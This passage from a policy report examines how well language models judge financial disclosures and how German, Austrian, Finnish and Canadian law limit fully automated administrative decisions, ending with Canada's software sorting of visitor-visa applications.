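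Advertisements raise the same problem. Dohotaru and colleagues foresee AI tools that check financial firms' social media advertising for claims that might mislead consumers. An advert might mislead even if its numbers are accurate, for example if it offers 5% interest in large type and says in small type that the rate applies only to the first three months. Software could quickly find many such adverts, which would be very useful, but an official would still have to decide which ones an ordinary customer would misunderstand.

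AI can also help find relevant passages. The Bank for International Settlements, a forum for central banks, worked with the ECB and the central banks of Spain and Germany on an experimental project called Gaia (Insurance Journal, 2024). They used AI to collect information on carbon emissions, green bonds and net-zero commitments from company disclosures, which follow no single standard. Finding a net-zero commitment is easier than judging whether the company has described it adequately.

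### How well language models judge compliance

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can judge passages from companies' accounts against the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a widely adopted set of accounting rules. The researchers drew 4,000 passages at random from 329 audited annual statements and paired each with the five rules that their search software ranked as most similar. After they dropped two pairs that their experts could not resolve, 19,998 remained. Three models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then classified each passage as complying with the rule, not complying, or falling outside the rule's scope.

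All three models agreed on 56% of the pairs. Human analysts labelled the rest without seeing the models' answers. On these harder pairs, the best single model scored about 71%, and a majority vote of the three scored about 67%. The researchers also trained a program on the analysts' labels. It combined the models' answers with the content of each pair and scored 82%.

The score is a weighted F1, which combines how often a model is right when it picks a category with the share of that category's cases it finds. It makes the models look better than they are because the rule did not apply in 74% of the harder pairs, so a program that always answered "does not apply" would score about 63%.

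The majority vote did worse than the best model because individual models have consistent biases. GPT-4.1, for example, found non-compliance too often. A supervisor therefore can't rely on a vote among several models to remove false flags.

People found the task difficult too. Three junior analysts labelled the same 161 of the harder pairs, including most of those on which each model had given a different answer. All three agreed on only 81. If trained people disagree this often about what a rule requires, some of the models' "errors" are probably differences in how to interpret it.

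A finding of non-compliance also means less in this test than it would to a supervisor, because it shows only that the passage alone does not satisfy the rule. Another page of the same report might. Before software could report that a company had left something out, it would have to match the whole report to the relevant rules. When the rules were new to the researchers' search software, its first fifteen results included only 45% of the relevant ones.

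Older models did worse. Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, tested six models from 2023 on 100 IFRS requirements and 120 requirements of German accounting law, using labels from auditors at the accounting firm PwC. GPT-4 was the best overall, averaging about 72% on IFRS and 59% on German law. But the auditors had answered "no" for 82 of the 100 IFRS requirements, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher on IFRS than GPT-4 did.

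Today's models are much stronger and would probably do better on both tests. However, neither test used banks' Pillar 3 reports. Both also used selected passages rather than whole reports, so they don't show how often a model would wrongly flag a company that had disclosed everything. A supervisor would have to measure that rate on its own files before relying on the flags.

### Why half the flags can be false

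The false alarm rate matters so much because most disclosures are compliant. As an illustration, suppose a supervisor checks 500 items at each of 100 banks, and 1,000 of the 50,000 items are missing or inadequate. Its software finds 95% of these gaps and wrongly flags 2% of the compliant items.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Compliant | 980 | 48,020 | 49,000 |
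| Total | 1,930 | 48,070 | 50,000 |

The software judges about 98% of the items correctly, but about half of its flags are false. A bank with no gaps would receive about ten false flags. The share of false flags rises as banks' disclosures improve. If there were only 200 gaps, the software would produce 190 true flags and 996 false ones, so about five out of six would be false.

The system would still save a great deal of staff time. If an official needs ten minutes per item, checking all 50,000 would take more than 8,000 hours, while checking only the flagged ones would take about 320. The software would miss 50 gaps, far fewer than the 1,000 a supervisor would miss by never checking. To estimate how many it misses, the supervisor could have officials check a random sample of unflagged items. They would need to check several thousand, because only about one unflagged item in a thousand is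 a gap.

Making the flags reliable enough to act on without a person would be much harder. For 95% of them to be true, the software would have to find the same 950 gaps while wrongly flagging only 50, or about 0.1%, of the compliant items. A check for a missing file might achieve this, but a language model that judges prose is much less likely to.

### From a flag to a fine

How the supervisor should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a false one would cause. An official can check an internal flag in ten minutes, so software can safely raise one about anything, including a vague explanation or a doubtful advert. False flags do harm, however, if the supervisor counts them towards a bank's risk rating before anyone has checked them.

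Software could also write to the bank about a missing table, a late file or a mismatched number. Many flags will be false, so the message should be worded as a query, such as "We could not find your leverage table. Please tell us where it is, or publish it." The bank can usually answer in a few minutes. If it does not reply, an official should look at the case rather than treat silence as an admission. Automatic messages are less suitable for flags about written explanations, because a bank may rewrite a good explanation just to satisfy the software.

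A person needs to confirm the gap before the supervisor publishes a notice about it. Without this check, 980 of the notices in the example above would be false. If the supervisor wrongly announces that a bank has failed to publish its capital figures, depositors may withdraw their money, and a correction the next day will not bring all of it back. It is safer to publish a neutral fact, as the EBA's hub does by showing when each bank submitted its report.

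Software should not impose fines for inadequate disclosure. Even when a bank's disclosure is inadequate, someone has to decide how serious the gap is, whether the bank was to blame and how much it should pay. Fining banks automatically whenever software finds a mismatch would resemble Australia's Robodebt scheme, which turned discrepancies in income data into debts.

Some real errors are too small to be worth a message to the bank. The ECB is introducing an error threshold below which banks will not have to resubmit supervisory reports, and Donnery and Amis expect this to reduce resubmissions by about 15%. A similar threshold for public disclosures would spare banks a query about a leverage ratio of 5.41% that should have been 5.42%. But size should not be the only test. An official needs to see even a small error if it hides a breach of a legal minimum, such as a published ratio of 3.01%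 when the correct figure is 2.99% and the minimum is 3%.

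## How German, Austrian and Finnish law limit fully automated decisions

Even with a good checklist, a supervisor needs legal permission to let software apply it. Germany, Austria and Finland each have a general rule on administrative decisions made without review by an official. The rules differ most in how they treat discretion. Germany does not allow full automation of decisions that involve discretion, while Austria allows it if the authority can settle in advance how to use that discretion. Finland requires an official to consider anything that depends on the individual case. All three countries must also comply with EU data-protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about individuals.

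### Germany excludes discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it for that type of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". In German law, discretion is the freedom to choose a legal consequence, such as whether to fine a fruit seller or close the shop. A margin of assessment is the freedom to judge whether a legal condition is met, as an examiner does when marking an essay. It exists only in the few areas where courts largely accept the authority's view.

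Section 35a doesn't permit any automation by itself. If a law says that the town must renew a stall permit for everyone with a valid certificate and no unpaid fines, the legislature can add a provision that lets software renew it. If the law says that the town "may" renew the permit, software cannot decide any application, even one that every official would approve, because section 35a excludes all discretionary decisions, however easy the case.

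The Act also requires an authority that uses automatic systems to consider relevant facts that a person has stated but the automatic procedure would miss. This should help a fruit seller who explains that the old office lost a receipt, but only if the system flags the explanation for an official.

Covilla reports that German scholars have criticised the test from both sides. Some object that it excludes too much, because German law already accepts some decisions without human involvement, when an authority's silence counts as consent, and because software could help analyse complicated facts even where the law leaves discretion. The first argument is good, but the second is weaker because section 35a restricts only fully automated decisions, so software can still analyse the facts for an official who then decides.

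The opposite criticism is that the test excludes too little, because German courts recognise a margin of assessment only in special cases. For most open standards, they assume there is one correct answer and check the authority's answer in full. Whether a trader is "reliable" is a typical example. Someone has to weigh the trader's past conduct, but the authority has no margin of assessment in the legal sense. Section 35a, read literally, would let a legislature hand this judgement to software. This criticism matters for bank supervisors because German banking law also requires managers to be reliable.

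### The separate rule for German taxes

The German Fiscal Code sets a different test, letting the tax authorities assess tax entirely automatically as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. German social security law uses almost the same wording, and neither rule mentions discretion.

If a nurse declares a salary and the usual deductions, and the figures match what the employer reported, the software can calculate the tax and issue the assessment. But if the nurse writes in the free-text field provided for such explanations that the employer reported the wrong amount, an official must deal with that point. The field gives taxpayers a simple way to reach a person before the decision, which a form with only yes-or-no boxes would not.

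The tax authorities may also use risk-management software to pick out returns that need checking. The Code requires officials to check a sufficient number of randomly selected returns as well, and they must be able to select any other case themselves. The random checks can catch underpayments that the software misses.

Under this form of exception routing, software can still issue adverse decisions, such as an assessment that demands more money than the taxpayer expected. Automating such decisions is easier to accept for income tax than for a banker's suitability, because most of the tax work is calculation and the authority can refund an overpayment. The general test in section 35a would also allow many tax assessments to be automated, since tax law usually leaves the official no choice about the amount. The tax rule adds a way to sort simple returns from difficult ones.

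### When silence counts as approval

In Germany, an application can also be approved without an official or a computer deciding it. Under section 42a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an approval counts as granted if the authority has not decided by the deadline, which lawyers call deemed approval. This applies only where a specific law provides for it, and the application must be precise enough to show what has been approved.

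The authority has three months to decide unless another law sets a different period. The period starts when the authority has all the documents, and the authority may extend it once if the case is difficult. If a fruit seller files a complete application on 1 March under such a law and hears nothing, the seller has a permit from the beginning of June and can ask for written confirmation.

Deemed approval is cruder than almost any software, because an application can be approved when a deadline passes even if nobody has opened it. A program with three rules would at least check whether the hygiene certificate had expired. The law may still apply deemed approval to permits that involve discretion, although section 35a does not let software decide them. This seems inconsistent if the reason for excluding software is that such decisions are too delicate for a computer.

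Stricter limits on fully automated decisions than on deemed approval can be defended, but only for refusals. Deemed approval never refuses anybody, it puts pressure on the authority to decide, and an official can step in at any time before the deadline. A fully automated decision can be adverse and take effect before any official knows about the case. These differences do not explain why software may not approve an application that would be approved anyway if the authority missed the deadline.

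Plans from 2026 would extend deemed approval to more permits. An office with enough staff to read every file in time would be little affected, but an overloaded one would approve more applications unread, including some from people who do not qualify. In an overloaded office, a simple automatic check for missing certificates and unpaid fines would make deemed approval safer, because it could alert an official to the doubtful files before the deadline and let the others pass.

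### Austria approves the system instead of each decision

Austrian law has long required a person to approve every written administrative decision, including those a computer produces in bulk. An unapproved decision has no legal effect. In March 2026, the government published a ministerial draft that would create a general exception, and parliament passed an amended version in the autumn.

The approval requirement came from ordinary legislation rather than the constitution. Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to the draft, cite a 1987 judgment in which the Constitutional Court accepted "computer decisions". According to the court, a decision needs no signature and need not originate in a particular person's mind. But the authority must have a "determining influence" on the process, and it must be clear which authority is responsible and that a computer produced the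 decision.

Under an earlier judgment, from 1980, an authority can have this influence without seeing the case if it approves the program instead of the printed decision and the staff who enter the data have no choices to make. This makes sense for fixed-rule software. The head of an office who approves a formula for waste collection fees has in effect approved every fee it produces.

Under the draft's new section 18a, the highest authority for a subject, such as a minister, decides by regulation which matters are suitable for full automation. The authority must consider how complex the facts and legal questions are, what current technology can do and how much time automation would save. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples of suitable matters, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in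 Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), a report by parliament's press service. The draft excludes decisions on appeals and sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as health data.

According to the explanatory notes, a matter that involves discretion can still be suitable for automation, especially where the authority can lay down in advance how it will use that discretion. For example, a town may have the power to grant "up to €300" towards a bicycle. If it decides that households below a certain income get €300 and all others get €150, software can apply that policy. The town has still used its discretion, but it did so once for everybody, so a family with an unusual reason for needing more will have to ask an official. Covilla describes a similar approach that Estonia has considered, in which internal guidelines would list the alternatives available to the software.

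### Austria's conditions for systems that learn

The draft requires an authority to sufficiently understand how its system works, document tests of the system and have an official approve it. The authority must also keep checking the results, be able to intervene at any time and prevent discrimination. For fixed-rule software, the head of the office can largely establish the authority's control by approving the software, because the rules determine each result in advance.

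Systems that learn from data must meet further conditions. The authority has to know what data the system was trained on, and only a documented test phase can show with enough certainty that the results follow the law. The system must not normally change how it reaches its results while in use. If the law changes, the authority has to check the revised system, approve it again and run another test. These conditions are sensible, and they rule out a program that keeps learning from its own past decisions.

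The weak point is the word "sufficiently". According to the explanatory notes, it means that the authority has enough information to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results, given the state of research on explaining AI. The notes also say that a stricter reading would make learning systems practically impossible to use. That difficulty is at least as good a reason to use simpler software for legal decisions as it is to relax the standard. An authority could forecast that a system will decide 98% of subsidy applications correctly without knowing which ones it will get wrong, or why.

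### Getting a person to decide in Austria

The draft lets people opt out of a fully automated decision at the start. Applicants can do so in the application itself, and other parties within a week of learning about the case. The opt-out is useful even if people can easily challenge the result, because somebody who knows that a case is unusual can avoid a wrong decision instead of having to correct it. However, it makes automation harder to plan.

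People can also object after the decision, without giving reasons. The objection cancels the automated decision retroactively, even if it was lawful, and a human must then decide the case. Muna Duzdar, a member of parliament for the governing Social Democrats, said that people have two weeks to object. The draft lets them challenge only the new decision in court.

Objecting is much easier than an ordinary appeal, in which people have to explain what the authority did wrong, but an objection cancels the whole decision. If a family receives a subsidy of €400 and believes it should be €600, objecting cancels the €400 too, so a family that needs the money this month may accept too little. An authority could reduce this problem by letting people ask an official to check the amount before they object.

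Objections also don't correct wrongful approvals. The draft therefore let authorities reverse automated decisions themselves, and the government consulted on two versions of this power. The first let an authority change or cancel an unlawful decision within six months. The second let it cancel any automated decision within three months without proving that the decision was unlawful, but it had to protect people's acquired rights as far as possible. The explanatory notes compare the second version to an emergency brake for errors that affect many cases.

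The law parliament passed sets a two-month period. In APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026), Elisabeth Kittl of the Greens objected that this still leaves people uncertain whether their decisions will stand. That matters to someone who spends a subsidy on a new boiler and then has to worry about repaying it. But two months is also a short time to find wrongful approvals, so an authority that wants to use this power well should check a random sample in the first few weeks.

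For penalties, the draft allows full automation of only two simplified types, which authorities often base on traffic camera images. People cannot opt out, but they keep the existing remedies. One type, the "anonymous" penalty, is for offenders the authority has not identified. It lapses if nobody pays within four weeks, and an official then has to start an ordinary investigation. A driver can therefore get an official to handle the case by not paying, although many will pay a small fine to avoid the trouble.

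The draft also regulates benefits that people receive without applying. Austria already pays some family allowances this way. The draft allows this only if another law provides for the procedure, only one party is involved, and the authority can obtain all the relevant facts automatically. This is a good use of automation because it reaches people who would never have applied.

### What the Austrian law leaves open

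Austria's lower house passed the law on 23 September 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, reports that the three governing parties voted for it and the Freedom Party and the Greens voted against it. The upper house approved it on 8 October. It takes effect at the end of the day the government publishes it, but under the draft, authorities may automate only decisions named in a regulation or another law.

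Critics mainly object to this design. Markus Tschank of the Freedom Party called the law too vague and too far-reaching, and said it authorises AI decisions in advance without clear limits. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens complained that the responsible authority, rather than parliament, will choose where to automate. A minister can act faster than parliament, which hardly needs to debate each fee notice, but the minister who judges whether a matter is suitable is also the one whose staff would save time. A public consultation before each regulation would let outsiders test that judgement with little extra work.

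Several critics would separate fixed-rule software from AI. epicenter.works, a digital-rights group, accepts full automation for clearly defined, low-risk, rule-based mass procedures, but argues that large language models work fundamentally differently. Veit Dengler, an independent member of parliament, made a similar point and said that limiting the law to pure automation would avoid the dangers. Fixed-rule software also makes errors, although they are easier to trace, so his claim is too optimistic.

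Members of the governing parties said that no decision would simply be left to AI and that the aim was to automate the use of existing data. The explanatory notes to the draft go further and describe how an authority could use a learning system to decide cases. If the government wants to allow only fixed-rule decisions, it can say so in each regulation.

The draft attributes an automated decision only to the authority, but ÖRAK, the Austrian bar association, argues that final responsibility must lie with a person. The official who approves the system is an obvious candidate. Klagsverband (2026), an anti-discrimination association, asks for checks at fixed intervals, with statistics that could show whether the system disadvantages particular groups. Outsiders could then verify whether the general duty to keep checking the system is being met.

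### Finland asks whether the case needs consideration

Finland's rules on automated decisions have been in force since May 2023 as part of its Administrative Procedure Act and its law on information management in public administration. An authority may decide a matter automatically if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do.

In Finland, people must write the processing rules in advance, based on the law and the authority's own view of what needs consideration. This excludes systems that derive their own rules from past decisions. Finland is stricter than Austria on this point, although it does not require a separate regulation for each type of decision. Any case the rules do not cover goes to an official.

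When a company reports a new address to the business register, software can check that the person who filed the notice may act for the company and that the address exists, and then register the change. A new company name is harder to automate, because somebody may have to judge whether "Northern Apple Juice" is too similar to "Nordic Apple Juices". An official can settle that point in two minutes and leave the rest of the registration to the software, instead of spending twenty minutes on the whole file.

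Unlike Finnish law, Germany's section 35a rules out full automation of a decision if any part of it involves discretion. The Finnish approach makes better use of officials' time, but the authority must identify beforehand which points need an official's judgment. For example, if nobody foresees that two companies might use the same address to hide a fraud, the software will process the address as a plain fact.

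Finnish law assigns responsibility more clearly than the Austrian draft. An authority must formally decide to put an automated process into use, and officials are responsible for the rules and for checking their quality. This is because the Finnish constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of what they do, and a computer cannot take over that duty. The people who wrote and approved the rules remain accountable even if they never see a particular file.

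The authority must state in the decision that it was made automatically. An individual must also be able to request a free administrative review, unless the decision grants what they asked for. For example, a company director who is refused a registration can ask the authority to reconsider before going to court.

Finnish Customs excludes sanctions from automation, a reasonable precaution because a penalty usually requires a judgement about blame. It is less cautious about reviews, some of which it automates. This seems odd at first, since people usually ask for a review because they want a person to look at their case.

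An automated review makes sense when the request only corrects a fact and the rules determine what follows. Suppose an importer of apples paid the full duty because a certificate of origin was missing. If the importer then supplies a valid certificate, software can recalculate the duty and refund the difference, and an official's review would mostly add delay. If the importer argues that Customs put the apples in the wrong category, or that the rule itself is unlawful, a person should decide. A person should also decide before Customs rejects a request, because the first decision was already automated.

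### A branch director's transfer under the three tests

The three laws would treat the transfer of Marta, the branch director in the earlier example, quite differently. The table shows how each would apply if the supervisor used the same six checks and its statute were worded so that it "may" approve a transfer.

| | Germany, section 35a | Austria, section 18a | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to automate | A specific legal provision | A regulation or another law that names transfers | The general law, once the authority has formally adopted the process |
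| Marta passes all six checks | An official must decide | Software can approve | Software can approve |
| Her brother's firm borrows from the new branch | An official must decide | Software can decide if the regulation and its rules cover such ties | An official must consider the tie |

In Germany, whether these approvals can be fully automated depends on how the legislature words the statute. It could replace "may" with a duty to approve every director who passes the six checks, and permit software to issue those approvals. That would remove discretion from the simple transfers, and a separate provision could leave the others to officials. The legislature would then have to set details such as the 50% limit on the size of the new branch, or let the supervisor set them by regulation. This is slower than changing the software, but it gives banks a chance to object to a bad threshold before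 it applies.

If German law instead provided for deemed approval, Marta's bank could get its approval simply because the authority didn't respond for three months, even though her brother's firm borrows from the branch. Software that detected the loan and alerted an official would be safer, even if it approved the simple transfers by itself.

In Austria, the supervisor could set the thresholds in advance and let the software refuse as well as approve. If the software refused Marta's transfer because of the loan, the bank could object without giving reasons, and an official would make a new decision. The objection would cancel the refusal retroactively, which should limit the damage to her record. It would still be better for the supervisor to send the file straight to an official, who could agree with the bank that head office will handle the loan. The two months in which the supervisor can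 cancel a wrongful approval may be too short, because bad loans often take longer to come to light.

The Finnish test fits the checklist best, because it separates the transfers that need consideration from those that do not. The local interests check is the difficult part. If the supervisor thinks an official should consider local ties at every new branch, no transfer qualifies for full automation, though the official could settle that point and leave the other five checks to the software. If the supervisor is content to rely on the director's declaration and the loan data, the software can approve the transfer alone.

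## Canada: human involvement set by the impact of the decision

The German, Austrian and Finnish rules depend largely on whether a decision involves discretion. Canada's federal government instead looks at how much harm an automated system could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in 2019, sorts systems into four impact levels. Software may decide cases by itself at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones, even if the rule is simple. Suppose a law ends a disability pension once the recipient has lived abroad for six months. The official has no discretion, but losing the pension could be disastrous, so the directive might still require a person to decide.

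The directive applies to technology that only assists officials as well as to full automation, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore can't avoid it by having an official sign each decision. The guide's examples include decisions on permits, benefits, entry to Canada, the approval of medicines and whether to investigate someone's conduct.

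The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, mainly to increase transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* reports that departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply.

The directive is a government policy, not a statute. According to *How artificial intelligence will change administrative law* (2023), by the law firm DLA Piper, such policies have legal force only insofar as they inform the duties of fairness that courts already impose. In 2005, for example, the Supreme Court of Canada held that prison authorities had acted unfairly by not disclosing the details of a scoring matrix they used to classify prisoners. DLA Piper expects similar reasoning to apply to algorithms.

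### From answers to a score

A department finds a system's level by completing the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. It must publish the final results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the department must describe |
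|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Why it wants to automate, and whether the clients include disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do and who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs and whether it learns while in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | What kind of decision the system makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, how long they last and whether they are reversible |
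| Data | 16 | 55 | Whether the system uses personal information, and how the department reduces bias |

The department answers another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, about what it has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting outsiders, keeping audit trails and setting up a way to challenge decisions. If it earns at least 80% of these points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. It then expresses the result as a percentage of the 169 points. A score of up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV.

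The deduction can determine whether a person has to make the decision. Suppose a benefits system has 92 risk points, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there if the department earns 59 points for its safeguards. A 60th point qualifies it for the deduction, which lowers its risk score to about 78 points, or 46%, and moves it to Level II, where software may decide alone. One more point for consultation or record-keeping does not make a wrongly refused benefit less harmful, though it makes sense to reward safeguards.

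The score also measures stakes less directly than the name "impact level" suggests. The questions about data carry slightly more points than those about impact. A system with the maximum score for both the decision and its impact would have 60 points, or 36%, so it would need at least 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. Most systems that handle sensitive personal information would probably score those points, but a system that makes very harmful decisions from a few simple facts might not. A safer design would require a human decision whenever the answers about impact are serious enough, regardless of the total.

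The Government of Canada also tells departments that don't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. It is not cautious for questions about risk, because a team that doesn't know whether its decisions are reversible would get a lower risk score than one that knows they aren't.

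### What each level requires

The table below follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief and easily reversible | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | High, difficult to reverse and possibly ongoing | Very high, irreversible and perpetual |
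| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever the service is offered | Same as Level I | Notice that also points to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for a refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | At least one qualified expert | At least two qualified experts |
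| Human involvement | Software may decide, while people check quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Recourse | Information on how to challenge the decision, by a route that is timely, effective and easy to access | Same as Level I | Same as Level I | Same as Level I |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

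Blycha, Myint and colleagues, who consulted the directive in November 2026, confirm in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires peer review from Level II upwards.

The individual explanation is probably the most useful protection for people whose applications fail. Under the draft, it must set out the main factors behind the system's output, for instance by describing their weights, and how officials used that output. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required individual explanations for refusals, but it did not require notice at Level I. The draft extends notice to every level, so people would learn about even the lowest-impact automated decisions.

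The rules on recourse are weaker. Departments must tell people how they can challenge a decision and make it easy to do so, but the rules don't give anyone a right to have a person decide the case again, as an objection does in Austria. This matters most at Level II, where the effects can be moderate and software may refuse an application without an official seeing it.

The draft also tells departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which an official overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. If officials repeatedly override the system for the same reason, it probably has a fault. But a system that nobody overrides may still be inaccurate, because reviewers often miss errors.

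### How Canada sorts visitor-visa applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort visitor visa applications from people abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the system's impact assessment, which rated the system Level II, and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research agency.

Suppose that Amina, who lives in Nairobi, wants to visit her sister in Toronto for three weeks.

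1. She applies, and the software sorts her application by complexity, using personal information from several sources.
2. If the application is routine, the software may find that she is eligible. If it does not, an officer assesses her eligibility.
3. In either case, an officer checks whether Amina is admissible, for example whether she has a serious criminal record. If the officer notices something that casts doubt on a positive eligibility finding, the officer may reopen it.
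4. The officer approves or refuses the visa. The software can't refuse anyone.

The software therefore automates one finding within the decision, and an officer still decides every application. Amina's application gets more human involvement than Level II requires, since the directive would allow software to issue the visa by itself. It also gets more than the ETIAS application of a visitor to the EU whose database checks produce no hit.

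The automated finding is a prediction, though. In one refusal letter that Das and colleagues quote, the officer refused the application because they were not satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada at the end of the stay. That can't be looked up in a register, so an officer predicts it from the applicant's money, job, family and past travel, and the software makes a similar prediction for routine cases.

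It does so with a decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of simple questions. The questions might be whether the applicant has visited Canada before and, if so, whether the last visit was recent. The program derives these questions from past cases. Finnish law requires people to write the rules, so it would not let such a program decide a case alone.

The National Research Council praised the decision tree for its transparency but suggested that IRCC also try more complex models. IRCC kept the tree because its results are easier to explain. This seems right for a decision that someone may want to contest, even if another model would have sorted a few more applications correctly. The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months. Frequent retraining helps the model adjust to changes in who applies, but it means that an application that would qualify for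 the routine group in February could fail to qualify in May.

### What officers do not see

IRCC doesn't show officers the sorting rules or the software's analysis of an application. This should reduce automation bias. If Amina's file were labelled "high complexity", an officer might look for a reason to refuse it instead of judging the evidence.

The separation can't be complete, because an officer who has to assess Amina's eligibility from the beginning can guess that the software did not clear her application. Officers who don't know the rules also can't tell when the rules are wrong. If the program treats everyone who has changed jobs recently as a complex case, officers will see many such applicants without knowing why, and the staff who monitor the software will have to find the pattern. IRCC's choice is reasonable as long as those staff compare the software's findings with officers'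 decisions and look for groups that the software sorts badly.

The secrecy also makes refusals harder to explain. If Amina's application is refused, the officer can explain the refusal but can't tell her why the software did not treat the application as routine. IRCC could explain that separately, using the system's records.

Officers' decisions may also depend on other software. Since 2018, IRCC has used Chinook, a tool that condenses long files into simplified views. Immigration lawyers complained that officers relied on these summaries and on standard refusal texts that seemed unconnected to the applicant's evidence. According to Das and colleagues, IRCC replies that Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI, and does not make decisions. Still, reserving refusals for officers protects applicants only if the officers read the relevant evidence, and an officer who reads only a summary may miss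 the letter in which Amina's employer confirms her leave.

### How applicants experienced the process

Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, written between June 2021 and September 2025. They used software to group the posts by topic, then read the three groups about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total. People whose visas arrive quickly have less reason to post, and the posts rarely mention the software that sorts applicants, so they are better evidence of what confuses applicants than of how well that software sorts them.

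Many applicants could not work out what the officer had wanted. One person described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The form asked about the transit, so the friend reported having C$1,500 for it and left out the money for the rest of the journey. The refusal letter said that the friend's financial situation was insufficient for the purpose of the trip. Other users respond to such stories with suggestions such as proof of property ownership or a letter from an employer. Some of this advice may help, but people with unusual circumstances are less likely to find a similar case.

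Users also often wrote about waiting. One said the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, while another reported an outcome after 270 days. These are individual accounts. The study did not measure waits, volumes or refusal rates, so it can't show whether the software made the process faster or slower.

A delay can matter as much as a refusal. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her when her baby arrived in November. Officers had already refused them once, and she was afraid that another refusal would harm their future chances. Visas that came after the birth would have lost most of their value to her. The impact assessment nevertheless rates the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only sorts applications and makes positive findings. Das and colleagues argue that such assessments underestimate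 the harm of waiting, and they are probably right, because approving a visa late doesn't undo the delay.

Applicants also suspected that nationality, earlier visas and the country they applied from affected the outcome. The assessment describes tests for bias, including by gender, but contains little about nationality or wealth. Outcomes could differ by nationality without the software being unfair, because applicants' circumstances also differ. Outsiders can't check whether it is fair, because IRCC has not published many of the documents behind the assessment. Das and colleagues call many of the claims about fairness and safeguards "internally asserted but externally unverifiable".

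### The argument for automating only favourable findings

IRCC's rule that software may find people eligible but never refuse them resembles the ECB's practice of sending refusals to a higher level. The main argument for such rules is that automated adverse decisions can do great harm before anyone notices. From October 2013 to August 2015, according to DLA Piper, a Michigan system called MiDAS decided without human involvement that people had committed unemployment benefit fraud, ended their benefits and imposed the maximum fines. The state's auditor reviewed 22,000 of these findings and found that 93% were wrong. If MiDAS had only been able to clear people of suspicion, it would have sent the remaining cases to officials instead of fining innocent people.

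Automating favourable findings also gives many applicants what they want sooner, and few of them will object that no person was involved. These are good reasons to apply the rule to visitor visas. But the rule has drawbacks that are easy to overlook because they don't involve a machine refusing an application.

The software will wrongly find some people eligible. The officer who checks admissibility may catch a few of them, but has little reason to reopen a finding if nothing looks wrong. This error is hard to test for because refusals are a relatively small share of past cases, so a program that found everyone eligible would still agree with the officers most of the time. IRCC's developers dealt with this imbalance by training the model on a smaller share of the approved cases. IRCC should also have officers assess a random sample of the applications that the software has cleared, without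 telling them which applications those are. Otherwise, it may retrain the model on the software's mistaken approvals.

Applicants whom the software does not clear can also lose out. Das and colleagues point out that sorting speeds up cases that were already straightforward and does little for the applicants who face the most uncertainty. Whether difficult applications take longer depends on how the department uses the time it saves. Suppose officers receive 600 simple applications a week that take ten minutes each and 400 difficult ones that take thirty. If software saves six minutes on each simple application, officers gain 60 hours a week, enough to decide another 120 difficult applications from the backlog, and everyone benefits. If the department cuts 60 hours of staff time instead, the difficult applications move no faster than before. If it also tells officers to finish the simple ones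 first, to improve the average waiting time, the difficult ones will move more slowly.

Nobody can appeal against being left out of the fast group. If the software wrongly treats Amina's application as complex, she receives no decision that says so. She waits longer, and an officer examines her application more closely than a similar applicant's. If this happens more often to people from certain countries, they may also be refused more often, even though a person makes every refusal. A department that automates only favourable findings should therefore publish waiting times and refusal rates by nationality, both for the applications that the software clears and for those it does not.

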